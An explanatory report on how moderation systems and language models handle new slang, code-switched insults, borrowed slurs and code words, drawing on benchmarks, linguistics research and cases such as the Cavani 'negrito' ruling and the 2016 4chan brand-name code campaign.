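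Korean blends gave models more trouble. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to name the original words behind 396 recent blends and abbreviations, such as "danmato", from the Korean for "sweet" and "tomato". The best model, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 50, and linguistics students did better on a sample. But GPT-5.4 scored 7.5 out of 10 at defining words from the full collection of 1,785 new expressions, and 8.7 when it also received a sentence containing the word. A model can evidently know roughly what many new words mean even if it can't reliably identify the words that form a blend.

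*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 new Chinese expressions. The best, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, correctly defined 68%, and GPT-5.1 defined 51%. Scores were similar for newly formed words, which include the Chinese for "keyboard warrior". The models answered without searching the web or reasoning at length first, so they could probably score higher. However, the researchers had removed sensitive and harmful entries, which presumably included many of the worst insults.

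In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 Chinese terms that seem harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning. Some are existing words with a new sense, and others are combinations of harmless parts, such as 田园女 ("country girl"), an insult for feminists. The collection also covers sexual and criminal slang. The researchers tested several systems on 490 sentences that used such terms in their toxic sense.

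| System | Toxic sentences detected |
|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation service | 0% |
| Perspective API | 6% |
| Best of the five moderation services tested | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model | 62% |
| The same model after training on similar examples | 88% |
| The same model after training, with web search | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without search | 92% |

Three of the five moderation services, including Perspective, did better on ordinary abuse, so the new terms caused much of their difficulty. Baidu's service caught none of the ordinary abuse either. Most of the small model's improvement came from training. Search helped more with terms the model hadn't known beforehand, raising their detection from 85% to 94%. It also corrected explanations, because without it the model sometimes flagged the right sentence for the wrong reason. Judging by the published scores,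 the version with search wrongly flagged only 2 of 134 harmless sentences. But the harmless sentences contained harmless new words, so the test doesn't show whether the model would flag someone for quoting "country girl" to complain about it.

A moderator can also supply an insult's meaning in the prompt. *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a paper about fixed expressions, tested GPT-4o on ten invented phrases, with their definitions included in the prompt. The model interpreted all ten correctly in new sentences. For example, it interpreted "trying to teleport Odysseus", said of a class planning to have AI summarise a novel, as taking a shortcut that defeated the purpose of reading it. Ten phrases are a small sample, but the result suggests that adding a definition to a policy prompt could enable a model to recognise a new insult.

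Web search can't explain an insult until someone has noticed it and described its meaning online. Cui and colleagues included a term only if the first page of Google results revealed its toxic meaning, so their test contained no insults too new for a search to explain. When incels invent a word in the middle of a conversation, a model has only the word's parts and the surrounding posts as clues. A familiar suffix such as "-cel" may be enough to reveal the insult, but a new compound of two harmless nouns has no such marker.

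## Insults in text that mixes languages

Many bilingual people use both their languages in one post, and an insult may be in a different language from everything around it. Suppose a Hindi speaker writes this to a friend who has just missed a penalty:

"Nice try, lekin tum gadhe ho."

The sentence means "Nice try, but you're a donkey", and in Hindi, calling someone a donkey means they are a fool. It combines code-switching and transliteration, which cause different problems for a filter.

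### Switching, borrowing and transliteration

Code-switching, which many computer scientists call code-mixing, means alternating between two or more languages within a conversation or a sentence. The example switches from English to Hindi at "lekin" ("but"). *Ceasing hate withMoH* (2021), a paper on Hindi-English hate speech, distinguishes switches between sentences, within a sentence and within a word. "Bahar accha weather hai" ("the weather outside is nice") switches within a sentence by using an English noun in a Hindi one. The word "trophyian" contains a switch because it adds a Hindi plural ending to "trophy".

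Borrowing takes much less knowledge of the other language. *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "This is a good baile!", which an English speaker can say knowing only one Spanish word, "baile" (dance party). Linguists decide whether a single foreign word is a switch or a borrowing by examining how it fits the grammar around it, and they classify most such words as one-off borrowings. When a language has fully adopted a foreign insult, people who speak only that language use it too.

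Speakers can also carry a meaning from one language into another without borrowing the word. Turkish speakers in the Netherlands say that they "did" primary school, using a Turkish verb in a Dutch way. An insult translated like this would contain no foreign word for a list to match.

Transliteration is a change of script. The second half of the example would be लेकिन तुम गधे हो in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, but the writer has spelled it in Latin letters. "Tum gadhe ho" on its own is transliterated but contains no switch between languages. Rudra, Rijhwani and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Language Preference for Expression of Opinion and Sentiment*, cite a study of Facebook in which 17% of comments contained code-switching and users seldom wrote Hindi in Devanagari.

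### Why people switch to swear

The linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele spent two decades studying how multilingual people express emotion. According to Rudra and colleagues' summary of his work, most prefer to swear and express emotion in their dominant language, usually their mother tongue. Dewaele argues that this is because emotionally charged words have a stronger effect in that language.

Rudra and colleagues looked for the same preference on Twitter. They collected 430,000 tweets from about 125,000 users, posted between December 2014 and February 2015 under Indian hashtags about sport, films, politics and current events. They then picked out 3,357 tweets with at least five consecutive words in each language.

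| | Hindi parts | English parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all swear words | over 90% | under 10% |
| Parts expressing a negative opinion | 22% | 14% |
| Negative parts for each positive one | 2.2 | 0.34 |

Tweets that were negative in Hindi and positive in English were about ten times as common as the reverse.

The figures for opinions are shaky because the researchers' program judged the sentiment of mixed tweets correctly only 63% of the time. It also used swear words as clues, so those figures partly repeat the finding about swearing. The swearing figure depends on how complete the lists of swear words were, and such lists tend to miss unusual spellings of Hindi words, which would make Hindi swearing look rarer than it was. The finding also concerns the whole Hindi part of a tweet, so it doesn't show that people swear at the exact point where they switch languages.

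In 2017, Grover, Agarwal and colleagues published a study of swearing on social networks titled *I may talk in English but gaali toh Hindi mein hi denge*, the Hindi part of which says that the abuse will be in Hindi. *Code-switching patterns can be an effective route to improve performance* (2020) reports that the study found a strong preference for swearing in the dominant language. Classifiers can learn this pattern. *Sociolinguistically Informed Interpretability* (2024) examined emotion classifiers for mixed Hindi and English, and the words the models treated as most negative included four Hindi swear words and one English one.

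The preference is weaker or different elsewhere. *EnTaCs* (2026) found that people who mix Tamil and English use more Tamil when being negative, but sentiment explained only 1–2% of the variation in how much of each language they used. *MaCmS* (2024) found that speakers of Magahi, an Indian language related to Hindi, used Hindi for negative comments and Magahi for positive ones. Some of the comments were on videos about the dominance of Hindi, so the speakers may have chosen Hindi to address the people they disagreed with.

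People can swear in another language for play as well as for emotional force. Auckle (2017), in *Youth discourse in multilingual Mauritius*, argues that playful conversation encourages young people to combine slang with code-switching, so a filter would find some of this swearing in friendly banter. *‘Bad’ Indian English on Reddit* found extensive multilingual swearing in two Indian forums whose rules forbid abuse.

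If Hindi-English users swear mostly in Hindi, an English-only filter could miss most of the swearing, even in mixed posts that are mostly English.

### One sentence in a moderation system

A moderation system often identifies a post's language first. The example has two English words and four Hindi ones, all in Latin letters, so any single language label is partly wrong. Software can label each word separately, but "ho", which is Hindi for "are", is also an English word. Rudra and colleagues used a program that labelled words by their letter sequences and correctly sorted 89.8% of test tweets into English, Hindi and mixed. At that rate, a system would send about one tweet in ten to the wrong tools before checking it for abuse.

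A system that uses an English word list will miss "gadhe" and may flag the post for "ho", a harmless Hindi verb that looks like a misogynist insult in English. A Hindi list will also miss "gadhe" if its entries are in Devanagari. Running both lists would help, but each would produce new false positives in the other language. Meta's practice of highlighting words from other markets' lists helps only if one of those lists includes the word in the writer's spelling.

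Listing every spelling of a Hindi insult is difficult because Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters. *Mind Your Language* (2018), an early paper on abuse in mixed Hindi and English, notes that spelling depends on the writer. People might write "gadhe", "gadhey" or "gadhay". If a word has three sounds that people spell in two ways each, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible spellings, before counting grammatical endings. Looser matching would catch more of these spellings but would also match more English words.

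A language model doesn't need an exact match, but its software may split "gadhe" into the English words "gad" and "he". Variable spelling spreads the word's appearances over several forms, which makes it harder for the model to learn what the whole word means. Words that combine two languages, such as "problem-um", an English noun with a Tamil ending, are harder still.

The classifier may have learned from text in one language at a time. Training it on mixed posts doesn't prevent every error. *Hate Speech Detection from Code-mixed Hindi-English Tweets Using Deep Learning Models* (2018) reported that a model trained on mixed tweets still made many errors on tweets with Hindi grammar and only a few English words.

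Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, examined how newer models represent mixed text. They assembled 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari, and mixed text in Latin letters. They then tested whether a model's internal representation of a sentence was closer to its counterpart in another version than to ten unrelated sentences. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. For mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, the success rates averaged over both directions were:

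- English and Hindi: 54%
- English and mixed text: 49%
- Hindi and mixed text: 33%

The models they examined also gave English words much more weight than Hindi ones in mixed text, which makes them poorly suited to users who swear mainly in Hindi.

The researchers next trained hate-speech classifiers on examples in one version and tested them on all three. XLM-R is another multilingual model, and Hing-mBERT is mBERT trained further on mixed-language text in Latin letters. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

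| Model | Labelled examples | Test: mixed | Test: English | Test: Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | English | 0.578 | 0.629 | 0.473 |
| mBERT | Mixed | 0.671 | 0.619 | 0.537 |
| XLM-R | English | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.623 |
| XLM-R | Mixed | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.607 |
| Hing-mBERT | English | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.389 |

When trained on English examples, mBERT scored five points lower on mixed posts than on English ones, and XLM-R only two points lower. Training on mixed examples helped mBERT a lot and XLM-R hardly at all, so an operator might gain as much by changing the model as by collecting mixed examples. But none of these scores is good, even on English posts.

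Hing-mBERT did better on mixed posts but badly on Hindi in Devanagari. Two models got the same score, 0.389, in four different set-ups, which suggests they gave every Hindi post the same label. A platform that adopted such a model to catch insults in Latin letters could stop catching those in the language's own script.

### Does mixed wording change the decision?

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (June 2026), Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan studied what happens to a post, which F1 scores don't show. They took English sentences labelled as hateful or not and used software to rewrite them in mixed Tamil and English. They also made versions entirely in Tamil, which left 3,017 test sentences in three versions each.

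Their classifier was mBERT, trained on the English versions. It gave each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and the system then chose one of three actions:

- allow the post if the score was below 0.031
- flag it if the score was above 0.80
- send it to a human reviewer otherwise

The researchers had set these thresholds on separate English sentences and kept them for all three versions.

| | English | Mixed | Tamil |
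|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent for review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Decisions that differ from the English version | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed-language version. For a sentence saying there is nothing bad about being a Muslim, it sent the English version to review and flagged the mixed one.

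The system missed less hate in the mixed versions mainly because it sent more uncertain cases to review. Of the hateful sentences it had wrongly allowed in English, it flagged only 12% in their mixed versions and sent 79% to review. Somebody would still have to read those, and the review queue would more than double. Bilingual users would wait longer for decisions and lose more harmless posts.

The results depend on the classifier. Another model, MetaHateBERT, flagged 2.9% of harmless posts in English and 43.6% in mixed text.

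The researchers also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed versions led to different actions. This reduced missed hate in mixed posts to 0.3% and false flags to 4.6%, but raised reviews to 35.5%. A platform has only the version the user wrote, so it would have to produce the other itself.

The study shows that wording alone can change a decision, but its percentages may not apply to real posts. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the machine-made sentences, but some of those they kept are still awkward. The mixed version of the sentence about Pacific Islanders reads "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", so clumsy phrasing may have caused part of the instability. They also didn't try adjusting the thresholds on mixed posts, which would take less work than training a new model and might reduce false flags.

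Few tests of large language models cover insults that mix languages. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) published *SEAHateCheck*, a set of thousands of short test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, but deliberately wrote most of them in a single language. They describe language mixing as a common way to evade filters in Southeast Asia and leave testing it to future work.

They did rerun the tests from an earlier collection, SGHateCheck, which includes Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Singlish has absorbed words and grammar from Malay, Tamil and Chinese languages, but many people use it as a variety in its own right, so these tests are only indirect evidence about code-switching. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 score of 83 and Google's Gemini 80, while Pangea, a smaller open model, had 64. Further training raised the score of Gemma, an open model from Google, from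 74 to 86.

The extra training examples for Singlish came from two collections of ordinary English posts, so the improvement suggests that Gemma needed training in recognising hate speech more than it needed training in Singlish. Such English examples might not help with a sentence like the Hindi one, where someone who knows only English can't understand the insult.

### Translating first

An operator can translate every post into English and then apply an English filter. A literal translation of the example contains "donkey", which the filter might treat as harmless. A freer translation might use "idiot", which makes the insult clear but may change how harsh it is. With a slur, the translator may have to choose between a neutral name for the group, which removes the contempt, and an English slur that the writer never used. The translation software also has to handle the same language switches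 and spellings that caused errors in the filter.

Mazumder and colleagues warn that machine translation can change how languages interact in mixed text. They used machine translation to build part of their collection, so their results may contain some of these errors.

Transliterating the Hindi words into Devanagari changes less. It would turn "gadhe", "gadhey" and "gadhay" into the same word, which a Hindi list could then match. But the software must first recognise which words are Hindi, including "ho". Mazumder and Anil (2026), in *A Two-Way Street*, a survey of research on mixed text and speech, report encouraging results for Arabic in Latin letters. In one sentiment study, a classifier had an F1 of 76% after automatic transliteration and 78% after transliteration by hand. Whether translation or transliteration works better is unsettled. One study of questions favoured transliteration,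 while another found that translation helped with sentiment.

### Training on both languages or on mixed text

Labelled examples from each separate language help models detect profanity in mixed text, and they are easier to find than mixed examples. *Beats, Bars, and Bad Words* (Niederreiter, 2024) trained one version of XLM-R to find profanity in everyday German and another to find it in both German and English. On German rap lyrics containing English words, the bilingual version's F1 was about 16% higher in relative terms, though neither version was trained on mixed text.

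Mazumder and Anil cite a study in which a model trained on separate Hindi and English hate speech had an F1 of 0.60 on posts that mixed the two languages. Adding mixed examples to the training data raised it to 0.63. Examples from both languages therefore seem a sensible start for an operator with no mixed data.

Training on mixed text can harm performance on the original languages, as it did with Hing-mBERT. Mazumder and colleagues tried to prevent this by training models to give the three versions of a sentence similar representations. For mBERT with English hate-speech examples, the scores were:

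| Extra training | Test: mixed | Test: Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | 0.473 |
| With the matching step | 0.639 | 0.609 |
| Without the matching step | 0.685 | 0.569 |

The matching step improved results on Devanagari text but reduced the gain on mixed posts. An operator whose users write in both scripts would probably prefer to use it.

A classifier can also learn from how a post switches between languages. *Code-switching patterns can be an effective route to improve performance* found that switching patterns differed between hateful and harmless Hindi-English posts, and added them to a classifier's input. This is risky for moderation because a classifier that associates switching with hate could flag more harmless posts by bilingual people.

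### Generating mixed text

Language models can produce mixed-language training examples cheaply, but the quality of the examples depends on the language pair. Mazumder and Anil cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish but mixed English and Tamil poorly. Ng and colleagues had native speakers check samples of machine-generated test sentences, and the speakers approved 86% of the Singlish sentences and 68% of the Tamil ones. Safety restrictions also stopped the models from writing some kinds of hateful content, so the worst abuse may be missing from machine-generated datasets.

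Bad synthetic sentences are hard to filter out automatically because existing quality measures are unreliable on mixed text, as Mazumder and Anil found. A generator may also switch languages in places where people wouldn't. If it put English insults into Hindi sentences as often as Hindi insults into English ones, a classifier could learn a pattern that hardly occurs on Twitter. Synthetic text can still provide extra training examples, but operators need posts by real bilingual users to measure how often their filter is wrong.

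## Slurs borrowed from other languages

A borrowed slur is an offensive word that came from another language and is now part of the everyday vocabulary of people who may not know its origin. It may not have been offensive when it entered their language.

A borrowed slur can resemble harmless words in other languages. Some of these words are cognates, which descend from a common ancestor. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, gives the example of Malay "baru" and Tagalog "bago", both meaning "new". One cognate can become an insult while the other stays neutral, as with English "knave", which came to mean a dishonest man, and German "Knabe", which means a boy. Other words look alike by chance, such as the English insult "slut" and the Swedish word "slut", which means "end".

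A borrowed swearword can look the same as an existing word in the language that borrows it. According to Uppsala University's *The fuck expletive is spreading across the world* (2019), Icelandic already had a word "fokk", for lazing about or leaving things unfinished, when the English swearword arrived and took the same spelling. Younger Icelanders no longer know the older meaning, so a teenager will read the word as swearing even when an older person writes it innocently.

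Related languages have many words that look the same. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like* (2026) lists 2,806 words that have the same form and meaning in Dutch and English, and 511 that have the same form but different meanings. A few belong in both groups, such as "monster", which in Dutch can mean either a monster or a sample. Most of these words are presumably harmless, but a filter that ignores language would treat each pair as one word.

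### "Kanake": from "person" to an insult

In Hawaiian, "kanaka" means "human being". According to the American Heritage Dictionary's entry *Kanaka*, English speakers borrowed the word to refer only to Hawaiians of Polynesian ancestry, or to Polynesians in general, and often used it disparagingly. In Australia and New Zealand it meant a South Sea Islander, especially a labourer whom employers had brought to Australia.

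German "Kanake" comes from the same Hawaiian word for "person". According to Wikipedia's *Kanake*, German speakers began applying it to southern European immigrants in the 1960s, when its connotations were more ambiguous. They now use it mainly as an insult for people with roots in the Middle East or North Africa, some of whom have adopted it as a name for themselves. Borrowing probably made it easier for the word to change targets and become offensive, because a word for "person" that refers only to certain people can take on speakers' attitudes toward them.

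The Hawaiian word is still used neutrally. Dictionary.com's entry for *kanaka* quotes a 2022 *Washington Post* article that calls Native Hawaiians "the kanaka maoli" while describing how they revived their traditional arts. "Kanak", one spelling of the German slur, is also the name of the Indigenous people of New Caledonia.

### "Kafir": from unbeliever to racial slur

The worst racial slur in South Africa, often called "the k-word" there, has the same Arabic origin as "kafir", which means an unbeliever. The Oversight Board's *South Africa slurs* compares two cases involving these words.

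In May 2021 a South African Facebook user posted in English about continuing inequality between Black and white people. The post mocked Black people who thought that living and studying alongside white people made them "deputy-white", and called them "good" k-words in Afrikaans. Facebook removed it. The user told the Oversight Board that the post encouraged members of a group to examine their attitudes, and a few Board members found this argument compelling. The majority upheld the removal because the user had chosen the most severe term in South Africa.

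The earlier case came from India and involved "kafir", spelled with one "f" rather than the two in the South African word. Facebook had interpreted the word as "non-believers", the supposed targets of a veiled threat, and had not treated it as a slur. The Board ordered the company to restore the post.

The extra "f" is an unreliable way to tell the words apart, because a filter that collapses repeated letters to catch disguised spellings would turn the South African slur into the religious term. The religious term can also be harmful, for example in a threat against non-Muslims.

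### English swearwords in Finnish

Borrowing can also make a taboo word milder. Vaattovaara and Peterson (2023), in *Hittoako damn tekee suomessa*, studied how Finns regard "damn" when it is used in Finnish. In spring 2018 they showed 445 people three versions of a sentence meaning "Oh, there it was, damn, I didn't see it at first", using either "damn", the mild Finnish oath "hitto" or the much stronger "perkele".

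| | "hitto" | "perkele" | "damn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be most likely to use it | 264 | 151 | 66 |
| Never use it | 59 | 70 | 211 |

Many respondents, including some who used "damn", said it had little force. One woman wrote that English swearwords were only combinations of sounds and that she didn't feel them in her heart. Several people used "damn" ironically or as praise, and one explained that a long "daaaamn" meant the same as "wow".

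The survey compares "damn" with Finnish words, not with "damn" in English, where it is already mild. The respondents were also volunteers, and fewer than a fifth of those who opened the questionnaire finished it. However, Vaattovaara and Peterson cite earlier studies which found that people generally consider borrowed swearwords milder than native ones. This fits Dewaele's finding that emotional words have more force in a person's dominant language.

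Finnish translators make a similar comparison in *Censorship and Taboo Maintenance in L1 and LX Swearing* (Beers Fägersten, Stapleton and Hjort, 2024). Several said "fuck" was weaker than its usual Finnish equivalent, and one argued that using the Finnish word every time would make a text harsher than the original. But some thought English speakers had weakened the word by overusing it, so borrowing may not be the main reason it is weaker.

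A filter with English settings could therefore be too strict about "damn" in a Finnish post. These studies concern profanity, so it would be risky to assume that borrowed slurs also become milder. An English slur may still fully hurt the people it targets when they read it, even if the Finn who typed it may have felt little.

### Edinson Cavani and "negrito"

On 29 November 2020 the Uruguayan footballer Edinson Cavani scored twice for Manchester United. A friend, Pablo Fernández, posted a photograph of him on Instagram with the words "Asi te quiero Matadorrr!!!!!" Cavani replied "Gracias negrito", with a handshake emoji. "Negrito" is a diminutive of "negro", the Spanish word for "black".

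England's Football Association (FA) charged Cavani under a rule against abusive or insulting words, which carries heavier penalties if the words refer to someone's colour or race. The FA's *Reasons of the Regulatory Commission* (2020) sets out the evidence. Fernández, who is white, said "Negrito" had been his nickname all his life and that he called his own son by it. David Wood, an expert on Latin America whom the FA consulted, said that South Americans commonly use the word for a man of colour, but that people familiar with the culture could recognise it as inoffensive between friends. He added that English speakers who didn't know this would probably be offended.

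The commission's translations of both messages turn a nickname into a description. It offered three English versions of the reply: "Thanks little black guy", "Thanks Blackie" and "Thanks Black". It translated the friend's message as "I love you like a bull fighter", but "El Matador" is Cavani's nickname, so "That's how I like you, Matador" would be closer.

The FA didn't accuse Cavani of racist intent. It argued that a "reasonable observer" who knew nothing about South American usage or the friendship would consider the words racially offensive. Cavani admitted the charge, so the commission only had to decide the penalty.

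The normal minimum was a six-match ban. The commission could reduce it to three for a written message if the player had meant no offence and could not reasonably have known that he would cause any. It found that Cavani met both conditions. He had been in England for about two months, spoke no English and had received no media training from his club. His 7.9 million followers counted against him because he had replied in public. The commission banned him for three matches, fined him £100,000 and ordered him to attend an education programme.

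English norms therefore determined the offence, while Cavani's background only reduced the penalty. The FA called the comment "insulting, abusive, improper" in its announcement, *Edinson Cavani has admitted a charge* (2020), though the commission had found that he wrote it out of affection.

Spanish-language bodies objected both before and after the ruling. The Argentine language academy had already asked the FA on 22 December to acquit Cavani and apologise, according to the Wikinews report *Uruguayan Language Academy rejects FA sanction against Edinson Cavani*. On the day of the ruling, Uruguay's academy, the Academia Nacional de Letras del Uruguay, accused the FA of cultural and linguistic ignorance. It argued that:

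- Many languages turn physical traits into forms of address. Uruguayan couples, friends and families call one another "gordito" ("little fat one") or "negrito", whatever the person's weight or skin colour.
- The setting, the person addressed, the variety of Spanish and the diminutive ending left affection as the only possible meaning.
- An insult has to be able to offend the person it addresses, so Fernández himself would have complained.

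The academy added that punishing Cavani made as much sense as accusing Uruguayans of wanting a monarchy because they call each other "king" and "queen" online. Uruguay's football association, AUF (2021), pointed out that the friend was also Uruguayan and shared Cavani's way of speaking. FourFourTwo's *Regulatory commission ‘surprised’ by lack of media training for Edinson Cavani* reported that the South American football confederation also criticised the ban.

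### Whose norms should count?

The academy makes a convincing case about what Cavani meant. Its argument about Fernández is weaker, because a slur can demean a group even when the recipient doesn't mind. Two white friends could use a real racial slur as a nickname, and Black readers could still reasonably object. The academy supports its account with a dictionary and general usage, neither of which shows how Black Uruguayans feel about the word.

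The FA can reply that Cavani wrote for a very large public, much of it in England, and that words can hurt readers whatever the writer intended. But the FA's reasonable observer knows nothing about the language of the message, and so could also object to a Spanish shop's advertisement for an "abrigo negro", a black coat.

Always applying the writer's norms would create a loophole. Someone in England could call a Black opponent "negrito" after a foul and then claim to have meant it as South Americans do. Where the writer comes from is useful evidence, but so are the relationship between the two people and the tone of their exchange.

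It seems fairest to ask first what the words meant to the people involved, and then use the wider audience's norms to decide whether the post needs an explanation. On this view, the FA could have told Cavani how English readers would understand the word and asked him to delete the post, though he had already deleted it. A platform could hide a post without penalising its writer, or offer a translation that keeps the nickname.

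The South African case was easier to judge because the writer, the person who reported the post and everyone who reacted to it had accounts in South Africa, so the Board did not have to choose between two countries' norms.

### One list per language or one for the world

Suppose a platform keeps a separate word list for each language. The German list contains "Kanake" and its variant spellings, the Afrikaans list contains the k-word, and only the English list contains "negrito", which the platform added after English readers complained. The platform could check each post against the list for its language, or against a global list that combines them all.

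| Post | List for the post's language | Global list |
|---|---|---|
| English news report about the Kanak people | allows it | wrongly flags it |
| "Gracias negrito", to a friend | allows it | flags it |
| English post that uses the k-word as an insult | misses it | flags it |
| Spanish post that uses "negrito" to demean a Black player | misses it | flags it |

The separate language lists miss insults borrowed from another language, while the global list flags harmless names and greetings. Moving "negrito" to the Spanish list would catch the last post but also flag Cavani's reply, because both use the word in Spanish.

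Dividing a language by region only partly helps. Castillo-López, Riabi and Seddah (2023), in *Analyzing Zero-Shot transfer Scenarios across Spanish variants for Hate Speech Detection*, note that hateful expressions can vary between regions that share a language. Meta accounts for this by basing its market lists on combinations of countries and languages or dialects. But Cavani was living in England when he wrote in Uruguayan Spanish for followers around the world, and the Turkish speaker in the Berlin video presents a similar problem. In a later decision, reproduced by CYRILLA, the Oversight Board found it unclear whether Meta also prohibits a word outside the market whose list includes it.

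A language model can use the context of the whole sentence. *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (2024) tested models including GPT-3.5 on the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay. These models detected some local meanings that a smaller model trained on that variety had missed, but they produced more false positives. Newer models may do better. Even a model that interpreted "negrito" perfectly would need its operator to specify whether Uruguayan or English norms apply.

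### Measurements of false positives

Published error rates for word lists rarely separate lookalikes from other ambiguous words. The closest evidence comes from research on translation. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), researchers translated English sentences about groups of people and searched each translation with a word list for its language. Native speakers then checked whether the matched words were offensive in context.

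| Language | Matches | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% |
| French | 898 | 0.1% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% |
| Simplified Chinese | 49 | 59.2% |

The low rates depend partly on the test sentences, many of which express love or hatred for a group. In translations from a more general collection, false positive rates were high, and the researchers confirmed only five offensive matches, four in Kinyarwanda and one in Simplified Chinese. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a paper on a Meta translation system, reports that 80–84% of matches in translations from English were false positives. The main causes were list entries that are offensive only in some contexts and mistakes in splitting text into words.

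The researchers used the list for the right language each time. A global list would add lookalikes from other languages to these errors.

Trained classifiers can make a similar mistake when operators use them on a new language. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether models trained to detect hatred of women and immigrants in one language could recognise it in another. The models misread harmless exclamations in the new language as signs of hate. One example is an Italian post that ends with a common oath literally meaning "pig whore", though the writer was only annoyed about breaking a washing machine.

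## Euphemisms, code words and emojis

Classifiers can mistake harmless swearing for hatred, and code words cause them to miss actual insults. Code words look harmless to a filter and to most readers, but people who know the code understand them as insults.

### Who should understand, and what the speaker can deny

The linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge explain euphemism in terms of "face", the public image that people try to protect for themselves and others. Speakers say "passed away" because a blunter word might embarrass or upset someone. A dysphemism, such as "croaked", is harsher than the occasion requires, and speakers usually choose it to shock or show contempt. In *Forbidden Words* (2006), Allan and Burridge count ethnic slurs as dysphemisms. They also point out that a word's form and its purpose can differ. Someone who hits a thumb with a hammer may use a mild word like "Sugar!"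 to swear, and friends may use insults as a friendly greeting.

Anyone who speaks the language can understand these expressions, but code words, dog whistles and "algospeak" hide their meaning from part of the audience or from software.

| Kind | Example | Intended audience | What the speaker can deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | "passed away" | everyone | nothing, and there is seldom any need to |
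| Dysphemism | "croaked" | everyone | very little |
| Code word | "skypes" for Jews | insiders | that the word refers to the group |
| Dog whistle | "inner city" | insiders, while others accept the ordinary meaning | that there was a second message at all |
| Algospeak | "unalive" for "kill" | human readers, but not the filter | very little, since readers understand it |

These kinds overlap. "Skypes", for example, is both a code word and algospeak, because it began as a way to get past filters. Algospeak isn't always hostile, since someone might write "unalive" so that a platform doesn't hide a post about a friend's death.

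Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) give a well-known example of a dog whistle in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan complained of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular". Many people took this as a remark about places, while others heard a stereotype of Black men as lazy.

Philosophers disagree about how such phrases work. Justin Khoo argues in *Code Words in Political Discourse* (2017) that "inner city" has no hidden meaning, and that listeners who already believe its residents are mostly Black draw their own conclusion about Black people. On this account, a politician who denies having said anything about race is strictly correct. Critics reply that any other description of the same neighbourhoods should then have the same effect, which seems doubtful.

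Jennifer Saul, in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), thinks that some dog whistles carry a message that insiders consciously recognise, while others work only on people who don't notice them. When George W. Bush used the phrase "wonder-working power", from a hymn, evangelical Christians could tell that he was one of them. Saul's main example of the second kind is a 1988 television advertisement that attacked the opponent of Bush's father by featuring Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed rape while on temporary release. It didn't mention race, but it appealed to the racial resentment of viewers who would have rejected open racism. It lost much of its force after Jesse Jackson publicly called it racist.

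Khoo therefore traces the effect to what listeners already believe, while Saul also holds speakers responsible for manipulating people who don't realise it. Saul accepts that someone can pass on a dog whistle unintentionally, for example by repeating a phrase from the news. Other scholars consider intention essential, as Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) note in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*.

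Deleting every post that contains "inner city" would be a poor remedy on either theory. The phrase means only what it appears to mean if Khoo is right, and pointing out the dog whistle may work better than removing it if Saul is right. Mendelsohn and colleagues' analysis of speeches in Congress fits Saul's view. In 1988 the speakers who mentioned Willie Horton were very conservative, but soon those who mentioned him were more liberal, presumably because critics were now citing the advertisement as an example of racism.

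### The brand-name campaign of 2016

On 22 September 2016, a thread on 4chan's politics board called for "Operation Google", a protest against Google's new software for detecting online abuse. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, describes how the thread urged people to replace slurs with the names of technology companies on Twitter and elsewhere. "Google" stood for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. That day, "google" appeared on the board at more than five times its normal rate and "skype" at almost twice, but users didn't write the original slurs any less often.

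Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected tweets containing these and similar code words over the following weeks. Some called for violence against "the skypes", while others meant the video-calling service, as in "I skype my mom everyday". Listing only the plural wouldn't have separated the two uses, because another user wrote of a relative who "always skypes me for family dinner". One tweet used four of the code words in their insulting sense, but only to warn a racist that everyone now knew what they meant, and the researchers labelled it harmless.

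They labelled 1,999 tweets and deliberately balanced hateful and harmless ones, so their figures don't show how common the code was. But Skype was a popular service, so most tweets that named it were probably harmless. Suppose 100,000 tweets a day contained the name and 500 of them used it as code for Jews. A word list that included "Skype" would flag all 100,000, and 99.5% of those flags would be wrong.

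A classifier that considered the other words in each tweet did better, but not well enough. It found 83% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless ones. In the invented example, it would flag about 417 hateful tweets and 24,700 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. No single clue was very informative. The strongest, a hashtag from Donald Trump's campaign, had a correlation of only 0.15 with hateful tweets. A filter that relied on that hashtag could flag ordinary Trump supporters who mentioned a real Skype call.

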